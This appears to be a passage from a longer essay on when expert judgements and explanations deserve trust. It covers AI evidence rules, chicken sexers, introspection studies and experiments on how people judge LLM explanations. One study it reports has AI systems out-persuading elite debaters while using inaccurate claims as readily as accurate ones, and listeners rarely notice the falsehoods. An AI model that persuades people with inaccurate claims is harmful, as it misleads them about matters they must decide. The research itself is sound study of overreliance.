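A computer program can produce something very like an expert opinion without an expert testifying. According to National Law Review's *AI Forensic Tools* (2026), a party who offers such output in an American federal court usually only has to show that it is relevant and authentic. Proposed Rule 707 would require machine-generated evidence to meet Rule 702's requirements if a party offered it without an expert and Rule 702 would have applied to a witness giving the same evidence. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* lists those requirements: the evidence must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. The advisory committee gave the example of a malpractice suit in which an AI report concludes that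 a doctor missed a diagnosis.

Nobody can cross-examine the program, so a hearing under the rule would probably focus on error rates, training data and validation studies, which many vendors don't want to disclose. Some critics fear that only rich litigants could afford the specialists needed to examine a complicated system. Others think the rule is too broad, because it would burden routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, or too narrow, because it would do nothing about a deepfake that a party claims is genuine. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reported in February 2026 that the Justice Department, which cast the only vote against publishing the proposal, predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation". The same article described the suggestions of Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, as especially influential.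 She would have the rule cover "computer-generated conclusions" instead of "machine-generated evidence". That wording fits the purpose better, because without the rule a jury would have to accept the program's conclusions on trust.

The proposal has stalled. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments on it. On 7 May 2026 the committee declined to move it forward. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, reported that the members wanted time to study a survey of nearly 1,000 judges and to organise a symposium. In June the committee above it sent the rule back for revision and further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for at least three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*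 describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence. For now, a party can often put a program's conclusion before a jury without first showing how often the program is right.

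## Whether people who get it right can say why

The forager is fictional, so her case doesn't show how often skilled people are unable to explain their judgements. Anyone who treats a missing explanation as evidence needs to know how often this happens. Since at least 1931, psychologists have studied how well people can explain their own judgements, although most of the people they studied were not experts.

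### Chicken sexing

The forager's best-known real-life counterpart is the chicken sexer, who sorts day-old chicks by sex. Egg producers don't want to feed males, and signs such as the comb appear only about a month after hatching. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that expert sexers claim to have no idea, in many cases, how they decide. They look at a chick's rear end and see that it is male or female. Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday* quotes a sexer in Horsey's paper who remembers a colleague telling him, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

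Philosophers often cite chicken sexers as people who know something without having reasons for it, which makes them a useful example for reliabilists. In Robert Brandom's version, the sexers think they tell the chicks apart by sight when they actually do it by smell.

Real chick sexers can at least partly explain how they tell males from females. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) worked with Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. Biederman had looked at a published set of photographs of chick genitals, on and off, for almost two decades without seeing how the males differed from the females. He and Shiffrar watched Carlson work and asked him to circle the part of each photograph that mattered. Carlson circled the bead, a bump about the size of a pinhead. The researchers then saw that the bead usually bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow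 in females. When they sketched the two shapes for Carlson, he agreed that this was the difference. Some other sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy".

Biederman and Shiffrar put the rule on a single sheet that took about a minute to read, and tested it on people who knew nothing about chicks. They classified 60.5 per cent of 18 photographs correctly before reading the sheet and 84 per cent afterwards. A second group, who took the test twice without the sheet, went from 59 per cent to 54. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, scored 72 per cent on the same photographs.

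Reading the sheet for a minute did not give the novices the professionals' full skill. The photographs mostly showed rare and difficult types, and the professionals complained about having to judge from pictures, since they can squeeze a live chick and watch the bead change shape. They reported getting up to 99.4 per cent right on live birds, at about 960 chicks an hour, while the novices had never held one. But after reading the sheet, the novices also tended to make mistakes on the same photographs as the professionals, and the correlation between the two groups' scores on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82. The written rule therefore seems to describe much of what the professionals respond to. It also works on photographs, which have no smell, so smell, the cue in Brandom's version, explains at most a small part of the skill.

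The rule doesn't cover the rare types, in which the shape of the bead is hard to make out. Sexers said that they reached 95 per cent accuracy in two or three months and then spent years learning these types, which they judged by matching the chick to types they remembered. One sexer counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard that there were over a thousand. Horsey's sexers may well be right that they cannot say how they judge such birds. For ordinary chicks, the cue was simple enough to draw, but none of the sexers could remember anyone showing them a drawing. They had learned by sorting live chicks while an expert checked the results.

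### Naming the wrong causes

Chicken sexers can say little about how they judge, but other people readily give reasons that miss what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had made a difference, virtually everyone said no.

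In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named things such as a detergent. Learning the pairs doubled how often students gave the answers that the pairs hinted at, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. When the researchers asked why they had said Tide, the students said that it was well known or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their own choices, they are usually inferring a plausible cause, as an onlooker might, rather than remembering what went on in their minds. On this account, their explanations can be correct only when the real cause is also an obvious one.

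Nobody in the stocking experiment could be right, because there was no best pair. An older experiment by Norman Maier is more relevant to competence. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together in several ways. Most missed the solution of tying a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked past, and they typically found the answer within 45 seconds. Even when he pressed them, fewer than a third said that the moving cord had helped. One participant, a psychology professor, said that he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Some participants had earlier seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited it with helping them.

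These people had solved the problem and could presumably have explained why a swinging cord comes within reach. They were wrong only about how they had thought of the solution. Someone who wanted to know whether it worked could disregard what they said about monkeys and test it by swinging the cord.

It is hard to say how often people are wrong about themselves in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had largely picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. This suggests that they hadn't rigged the results, but not that the situations were typical. In 1978, two other psychologists objected that their paper never defined the mental processes people supposedly can't report. When these critics reanalysed a related experiment, they found clear evidence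 that participants had access to those processes.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the stockings confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might correctly report that she chose the last pair because it felt softest, without knowing that it felt softest because it came last. Similarly, the forager's "It looks wrong" may accurately report the last step in her judgement, even if she doesn't know what makes a mushroom look wrong to her.

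It also matters when people give their account. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats the debate between Nisbett and Wilson and their opponents, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, as typical of the polarised positions on introspection. Ericsson and Simon thought that people could usefully report their thoughts during a task, even if they explained them badly afterwards. Later experiments supported the claim about explaining afterwards, because people who described their thoughts after finishing forgot or invented a good deal. An interviewer would therefore do better to ask the forager what she is thinking while she sorts than to question her afterwards.

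### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues went further in 2005 by asking people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they chose it. On three of the 15 trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected.

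People noticed only about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. Counting everyone who later claimed to have been suspicious raised the figure to about a quarter. In the other cases they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected, and some mentioned details that only that face had, such as earrings. In a follow-up, the researchers compared these explanations with explanations of real choices and found surprisingly few differences.

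This is evidence against treating detail and confidence as signs that a self-report is faithful. It is weaker evidence about experts, because nobody can be wrong about which face they like and the participants had no special skill to draw on. The forager does have such a skill, and she might well notice if somebody handed her a mushroom from the wrong basket.

### What experts leave out

Experts who teach have more practice than shoppers at describing what they do, but they still leave out a lot. In 2010 Maura Sullivan and colleagues filmed three surgeons at the University of Southern California teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open the airway through the neck. The researchers compared each lesson with a list of 46 steps they had compiled from detailed interviews with surgeons. On average, the teachers left out about half of the 27 actions and nearly three quarters of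 the five decisions. In interviews, the same surgeons described 44 per cent of all the steps without help, and 66 per cent once the interviewer used more structured questions.

Three surgeons is a very small sample. The list also came from interviews, so it couldn't include any step that none of the surgeons managed to put into words. If there were such steps, the figures understate how much the teachers left out.

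Cognitive task analysis is an interview method that asks experts about particular cases instead of general rules. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe its use with nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. By going through specific incidents with them, researchers identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who tried to justify a correct judgement from a general textbook might have abandoned it. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the cues, and the researchers turned them into a training programme for new staff.

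### When unexplained intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein came to the subject from opposite sides. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting flaws in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options. They nevertheless agreed on two conditions that someone must meet before other people should trust her intuition:

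- her environment must be regular enough to contain cues that reliably go with particular outcomes;
- she must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Neither condition requires her to be able to name the cues. Kahneman and Klein follow Herbert Simon in treating skilled intuition as recognition, and a small child can recognise a dog without being able to say what makes it a dog.

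A building about to collapse in a fire probably gives some sign of it, so a commander can learn to recognise the danger. A share trader has no such signs to learn, however long he trades, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that could predict it. A regular environment can still be uncertain. In poker, for example, skilled players lose plenty of hands but win more over time.

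Chicken sexing meets both conditions unusually well. A professional sorts about a million birds a year, and when sexers disagreed about a bird, they cut it open to check. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers 1 cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. At those rates, a sexer who was right 97 per cent of the time would have lost money, and one who improved from 98 to 99.4 per cent would have nearly tripled her pay.

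Feedback can also teach people the wrong thing. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions kept coming true.

Kahneman and Klein do not count confidence as a condition for trusting an intuitive judgment. They argue that people feel sure when their information fits together, even if it is poor or repetitive. Lucky guesses and skilled recognition also feel the same to the person making the judgment. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and was convinced he could predict how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he still felt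 just as certain about each new candidate.

Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists but develops only under conditions that can be specified. A person may meet those conditions in one part of her job but not another. Auditors, for example, can be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud.

The forager clearly meets the first condition, because a poisonous species stays poisonous from one year to the next. She gets feedback when she calls a poisonous mushroom edible, because a neighbour falls ill, but not when she calls an edible one poisonous, because it gets thrown away. In both of her mistakes in the laboratory's test, she called an edible mushroom poisonous. Some chicken sexers deliberately used a similar gap by calling doubtful chicks male, so that any mistakes would be discarded with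 the unwanted birds and go unnoticed.

Working in a regular field with quick feedback doesn't prove that a particular person is skilled. Kahneman and Klein think talent matters too, and some people learn little from thirty years of good feedback. But a novice can often find out how regular a field is and how quickly its practitioners learn of their mistakes, even if he can't understand anything they say.

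### Methods that nobody can fully explain

Klein's commanders learned much of what they knew from fires they had fought themselves. A community can also develop a method that works without any of its members learning why it works. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example is bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them.

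Boiling alone removes the bitter taste from manioc and prevents immediate sickness, but it can leave enough cyanide to harm people over years. A cook who skipped the later steps would save hours of work and see nothing wrong for a long time, so she could hardly learn from experience what those steps were for. Henrich says that the Portuguese took manioc to Africa without the processing methods, and cyanide poisoning from manioc remains a problem there. People who live on bitter manioc generally know that it is poisonous, but they may be unable to say why it takes so many days to make it safe.

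In 2019, a team of anthropologists and psychologists reported a laboratory version of this process, using 14 chains of five students in Lille. Each student had five attempts to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. The next student in the chain saw the last two designs and their times. After each student's turn, the researchers tested how well the student could predict which of two wheels would be faster.

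Between the first student and the fifth, the average speed of the final wheel rose from about 124 to 146 metres an hour, close to the maximum of 154. The students' understanding didn't improve. Their scores on the prediction test stayed at about 4.5 out of 10, which the researchers considered better than chance.

In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory of the wheel and pass it on, but these chains didn't build faster wheels. A wheel's speed depends on how close its weights are to the centre and whether it is balanced. Students who inherited a theory about only one of these factors understood that one better and the other worse than students who inherited no theory. They also tried a narrower range of designs. Focusing on the factor in their theory kept them from learning about the other.

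The experiment shows that a method can improve without its users understanding it any better, at least when they get a clear result after every attempt. But the students were beginners with five tries each, and the wheel was a simple problem. We can't tell from this experiment whether people who spend their lives making something remain as ignorant of how it works.

Cases like these challenge Hardwig's view that a chain of trust has to end with somebody who has the evidence. A Tukanoan girl who learns from her mother how to prepare manioc has good reason to trust the method, since people who use it stay healthy. But if she traced it back through her grandmothers, she might never reach anyone who knew what each step did. She also resembles the forager in an unfamiliar wood, because if the plant or the tools changed, she would have trouble telling which steps she could safely drop.

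### Stating the expert's rule for her

Outsiders can sometimes turn an expert's judgements into a formula that is more accurate than the expert. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge, from personality tests, whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements and tried it on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, mainly because a formula, unlike a person, always gives the same result for the same evidence. But a formula can predict a clinician's judgements without describing how she thinks.

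Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with a language model and ordinary sentences in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used extracts from real online maths lessons with children in the first to fifth grades. Each extract ended with a child's mistake, followed by replies from a novice tutor and an expert. In one, a child said that Mike, who had four cookies and ate three, had ten left. The novice told the child it was a good try and awarded a point. The expert also praised the attempt, but suggested drawing the four cookies and erasing three.

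The researchers gave 320 of these extracts to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking process. It listed eight steps. For comparison, they used a three-step framework an earlier team had developed by interviewing four expert tutors. They then recruited people with no experience of tutoring maths, gave them different kinds of guidance, and asked them to reply to five new mistakes. After exclusions, 456 people remained. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers compared the average with the score of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

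| Guidance the novices received | How far they scored below the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing any lessons | 0.48 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote from the lessons, limited to three | 0.46 |
| The three-step framework from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote from the lessons, with no limit | −0.09 |

Novices who received the eight steps scored about as well as the experts, although the margin of error for the difference was wide (−0.78 to 0.61). They also did clearly better than novices who received the framework from the interviews. Cho and colleagues think this supports Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell", and suggests that a model can put some of that untold knowledge into words.

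The results support a more modest claim, because most of the advantage over the interview framework came from the score for caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. One of the eight steps is to begin by acknowledging the student's effort, and about 60 per cent of the replies from the group given those steps opened with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try". The expert tutors could also say that children need encouragement. Their framework includes it, but as one item in long menus of possible strategies and intentions, which is a poor format for a beginner with five replies to write.

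In a related test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, with different guidance each time. Overall scores did not differ significantly between the eight steps and two universities' tips on correcting students in any subject. The eight steps did produce more useful replies, which is better evidence that the model had learned something specific to teaching maths.

A further problem is that the same model wrote the guidance and marked the replies. Cho and colleagues checked its marks against those of eight experienced tutors on 40 replies. The marks agreed fairly well overall (a rank correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54), which matters most for learning. The main results held with other recent models, though an older and weaker one, Claude 3 Haiku, failed to extract guidance that improved the replies. Cho and colleagues did not measure whether any child learned more.

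The study also didn't test whether the eight steps describe how the expert tutors think. The tutors' replies are often only a few sentences long, and a tutor who writes "Let's try to draw a picture" may not have gone through eight steps first. The list could be good advice for novices even if it doesn't describe anyone's reasoning, but then it wouldn't explain why a particular expert gave a particular answer.

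### What a failure to explain is evidence of

In a regular environment with good feedback, a skilled person's inability to explain herself is weak evidence against her. Nobody seems to have measured how many chicken sexers can state a good rule, but suppose that 30 per cent of skilled ones and 20 per cent of unskilled ones can. A hatchery owner who is 80 per cent sure that a sexer is skilled should still be about 78 per cent sure after she fails to state one. He would learn far more by checking one tray of her chicks. A trader's inability to explain his hunches about share prices also changes little, because there was already little reason to trust them.

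Still, experts who can explain nothing about how they judge are less common than the stories about chick sexers suggest. Carlson could circle the part of the picture that mattered, and the surgeons could describe nearly half of an operation without help. A visitor might therefore learn more from the forager by asking which part of a mushroom she looks at than by asking why it is edible.

When someone can't explain a judgement, it is often because nobody has yet asked her in the right way. The nurses needed an interviewer to go through the cases of particular babies with them, and the chick sexers needed the help of two psychologists. The forager has only tried once, by herself, to find a rule for her grandson. Someone could hand her pairs of similar mushrooms, cover the stems and then the gills, and see when she started making mistakes. A rule that is right 84 per cent of the time would help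 a beginner sort chicks but could kill a beginner picking mushrooms to eat, so any rule that emerged would need testing on new mushrooms.

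## Whether listeners can tell a good explanation from a bad one

An explanation is evidence about its source only if the listener can tell whether the explanation is good. The calculation about self-described foragers assumed that the visitor would recognise which of them explained their verdicts well. Psychologists first tested this ability on explanations written by people, and researchers have since tested it on explanations from AI systems.

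### Overrating one's own understanding

Listeners judge an explanation partly by whether they feel they now understand. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people's sense of understanding can be a poor guide to how much they understand. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, people first learned a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then used it to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener. Next they wrote out, step by step, how four of these things worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the mechanisms.

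Psychologists call this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil found that it was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers have found it in children and in experts. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses one likely cause, which is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how its parts work. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone, not how it uses radio waves.

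These experiments tested what people thought they already knew, so they are only indirect evidence of how people judge a stranger's explanation. But the visitor could easily make the same mistake about the lecturer's account of liver toxins, and think he understands it until somebody asks him to repeat it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one when they believe it comes from an authority, and predicts that easy access to AI systems will make such illusions more common.

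The experiment also suggests that trying to write the explanation out is a partial remedy. The visitor would quickly find the gaps in his understanding, but he still wouldn't know whether the lecturer was right, because a false account can be just as easy to repeat as a true one.

### Irrelevant brain science

In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave 81 novices short descriptions of psychological phenomena and asked them to judge an explanation of each. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* describes the good explanations as giving a reason for the phenomenon and the bad ones as merely restating it. Some explanations of each kind also mentioned the brain in a way that added nothing to the reasoning. A similarly bad explanation of why a mushroom makes people ill would be that eating it is harmful. Adding that chemical analysis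 of the cap shows this would be like adding the irrelevant mention of the brain.

Weisberg's team found that irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to people but didn't improve their ratings of good ones. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* reports that the team got the same result with students in an introductory neuroscience class. A follow-up by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins found that the effect didn't depend on the explanation's length or on jargon. According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, experts in the follow-up thought the neuroscience made even the good explanations worse, but the other participants rated explanations more highly with it.

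People can also like an explanation for reasons that have little to do with whether it is correct. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists studies in which people preferred explanations that were longer, included more causes, or added an empty label for the thing being explained. A source can do all of this without knowing anything about the subject.

The speaker's title also affects how credible listeners find a statement. In a study of more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, Hoogeveen and colleagues attributed obscure, deliberately meaningless statements to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) analyzes a sample of 301 of these participants, whose average credibility rating was 4.34 out of 7 when the speaker was a scientist and 3.69 when he was a guru. People who could judge the statements themselves would presumably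 have rated both speakers much lower.

### Judging how a source got its answers

Small children can judge some things about a source without evaluating its explanations. After preschoolers watch one person name familiar objects correctly and another name them incorrectly, they prefer the accurate person's names for new objects. In 2011, Shiri Einav and Elizabeth Robinson found that four-year-olds also preferred an informant who had been right unaided to one who had been right with help.

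This preference is sensible, since the helper may be absent next time. The visitor could apply the same test to the lecturer, because he can see whether the lecturer is reading from a phone even if he doesn't understand what is said about gills. But the children were judging what they had watched the informants do, so their success doesn't show that anyone can tell a sound argument from an unsound one.

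Adults seem to hold a missing explanation against a source, at least on scientific subjects. Davoodi and Lombrozo asked about 1,000 people to consider a scientific or religious belief they held, and to imagine that a trusted expert who shared it said nobody knew how it worked. Guan reports that people predicted their confidence in the scientific belief would fall by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, from 5.93, and their confidence in the religious one by 0.61 points. These are people's predictions about themselves, which Nisbett and Wilson's experiments give some reason to doubt.

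Language models now also judge sources for people, and Guan tested how six of them do it. The models read about two villagers who had forecast a river's level for 20 weeks. One had been right 18 times and the other 10. The models then rated claims about other matters, such as whether conditions in the goat pens were causing a fever. Five of the six gave such claims 18 to 30 points more credence out of 100 when the better forecaster endorsed them.

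That advantage was smaller in every model when the better forecaster said a river spirit advised him than when he said he read a marked post in the water. In two models, it was as small or smaller when he credited an intuitive sense of the river, which is roughly what the forager says about mushrooms. Some discount is reasonable because the claims were not about the river, and someone who takes measurements may also observe goats more carefully. The discount would be harder to defend if the question were about next week's river level.

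### Longer explanations and more trust

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people can use a language model's explanation to tell how likely its answer is to be right. Their 301 participants saw exam or trivia questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The researchers also recorded the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, which users don't normally see.

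The two can be compared by how often each gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Someone who could distinguish them perfectly would do this every time, and someone guessing would do it half the time. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer in 75 to 78 per cent of pairs, depending on the model. People who read the models' ordinary explanations gave the right answer a higher estimate in only about 59 or 60 per cent of pairs. The explanations therefore left out most of the information about likely mistakes that the models' internal confidence contained.

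In a second experiment, people saw long explanations, short ones, or a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [B]." They trusted the answer more when the explanation was longer, but longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with bare statements. Both scores are low partly because the researchers varied how sure the model sounded without regard to its internal confidence, so the wording was often misleading.

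When Steyvers and colleagues considered only cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, people estimated more accurately how likely the model was to be right. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one. Across the exam experiments, people gave the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model's answer was right 39 per cent of the time.

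People can also become more confident about predicting a model's answers without getting much better at it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Reading its explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

These results suggest that models may not learn to explain themselves well by learning what people like. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that developers often train models on people's preferences between responses, and that people tend to prefer longer ones. Such training could make explanations more satisfying without making them more useful as a test of expertise.

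### Explanations, sources and opposing arguments

Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions and prepared responses from an invented model called Theta. Each response was either right or wrong and came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. An explanation made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Links made people more likely to accept right answers, though by less than explanations did, and less likely to accept wrong ones.

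People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. This fits Goldman's view that a novice can catch some bad arguments even when he cannot confirm good ones. However, only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so the finding rests on very few examples. Checking for contradictions also cannot expose a false explanation that is consistent.

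Sources do not always make people suitably cautious. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims using either retrieved passages or a model's explanation. Those with passages were more confident than those with explanations, even when their judgements were wrong. *PaperTrail* (2026) reviews experiments with other warnings, such as highlighting words the model is uncertain about. These warnings made people accept fewer wrong answers, but often slowed them down and did not consistently help them rely on the model when they should.

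Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation. Their participants had finished high school and knew enough science to follow an explanation, but generally couldn't solve the problems, which came from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They were split into five groups of 25, and each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The table's rates for wrong answers follow from the other figures in the paper.

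| What people saw with the answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only seeing arguments on both sides really helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but their figures are less clear. People who saw the model's full reasoning made just as many correct judgements as those who saw arguments on both sides. Among the answers people accepted, the share that were wrong was highest when they saw no explanation. The groups were also small. Even if every judgement were independent, the difference in correct judgements would have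 to be about 10 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and the largest difference was less than 7.

An argument against an answer may still help, because a listener who has heard only one side has nothing to compare it with. Proposals to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge rest on the same idea. But someone who cannot evaluate one argument may not be able to evaluate two, and participants who saw both sides still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

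### Why persuading people doesn't show that a claim is true

If listeners could judge explanations well, the most persuasive source would usually have the best case. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that it does. In the experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages about it with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI.

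The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the policies, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They raised people's agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three then practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results.

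The AI lost its advantage over these coached debaters when the researchers made it write messages as short and slow as theirs. This cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). The researchers identified and checked the claims with an automated system, so some of its verdicts may be wrong.

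Listeners were bad at noticing falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how much listeners suspected the persuader of lying or inventing things. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

Persuading people is evidence that a claim is true only if true claims persuade more often than false ones. In these conversations, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, so a listener who learned that somebody had changed his mind would have learned little about whether that person was right. The AI systems also had instructions about which position to defend, so they didn't choose it based on the evidence. In another of the experiments, an AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the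 Children as professional canvassers did, compared with a neutral chat, but that result doesn't show whether the charity deserves the money.

Among people surveyed again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The listeners were paid volunteers who lost nothing by being wrong about a policy, so they had little reason to check what they heard. A patient deciding whether to have an operation might listen more critically.

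### When an explanation makes an answer cheaper to check

Earlier researchers had hoped that explanations would help people catch an AI system's mistakes, but they got mixed results. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews 29 tests in which a person made decisions with AI advice and an explanation. In only eight of the 29 did the person and the system together do better than either would have done alone. In three of those eight, they also did so when the person saw the system's advice and its confidence without an explanation. In the other five, the explanation seemed to help, and these were the only tests in which it let the person check the answer.

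Fok and Weld illustrate the difference with two examples. If a system gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that says so, the reader can check the answer in seconds. If it labels a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review to find that the reviewer calls the film terrible. The highlighting may accurately show what influenced the system without revealing that its answer is wrong. Fok and Weld therefore argue that, for a single decision, being able to check the answer matters more than knowing how the system reached it.

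They classified the tests themselves, knowing the results, which weakens the evidence from their table. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea more directly by varying how hard an answer was to check. People had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with a suggestion from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

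In small mazes, highlighting the suggested route did not change how often people accepted wrong suggestions, because they could easily solve the maze themselves. In large mazes, where checking a route was much easier than finding one, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the route was highlighted. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but was tedious to follow, and did no better than giving no explanation. When the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall, people accepted none of the wrong suggestions, although only 15 people saw this version.

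Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the results by proposing that people check an answer when avoiding a mistake seems worth the effort. Suppose an AI is wrong one time in five and checking always leads to the right answer. If each right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth an average of 10 cents. If it earns 1 cent, checking is worth a fifth of a cent, and hardly anyone would trace a route through a large maze for that. In the experiment, people did accept fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent.

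This helps to reconcile the mixed results. An explanation helps people catch mistakes when it makes the answer easier to check, and otherwise it mostly adds to their trust or does nothing. Theta's links made its answers easier to check because readers could open them, but its explanations mostly gave people more claims to check. This account does not explain as well why arguments on both sides might have helped people judge exam answers, since neither argument let them verify the solution. A better test would hold a current model's answer and explanation fixed and vary only the effort needed to check the answer, which none of these newer experiments did.

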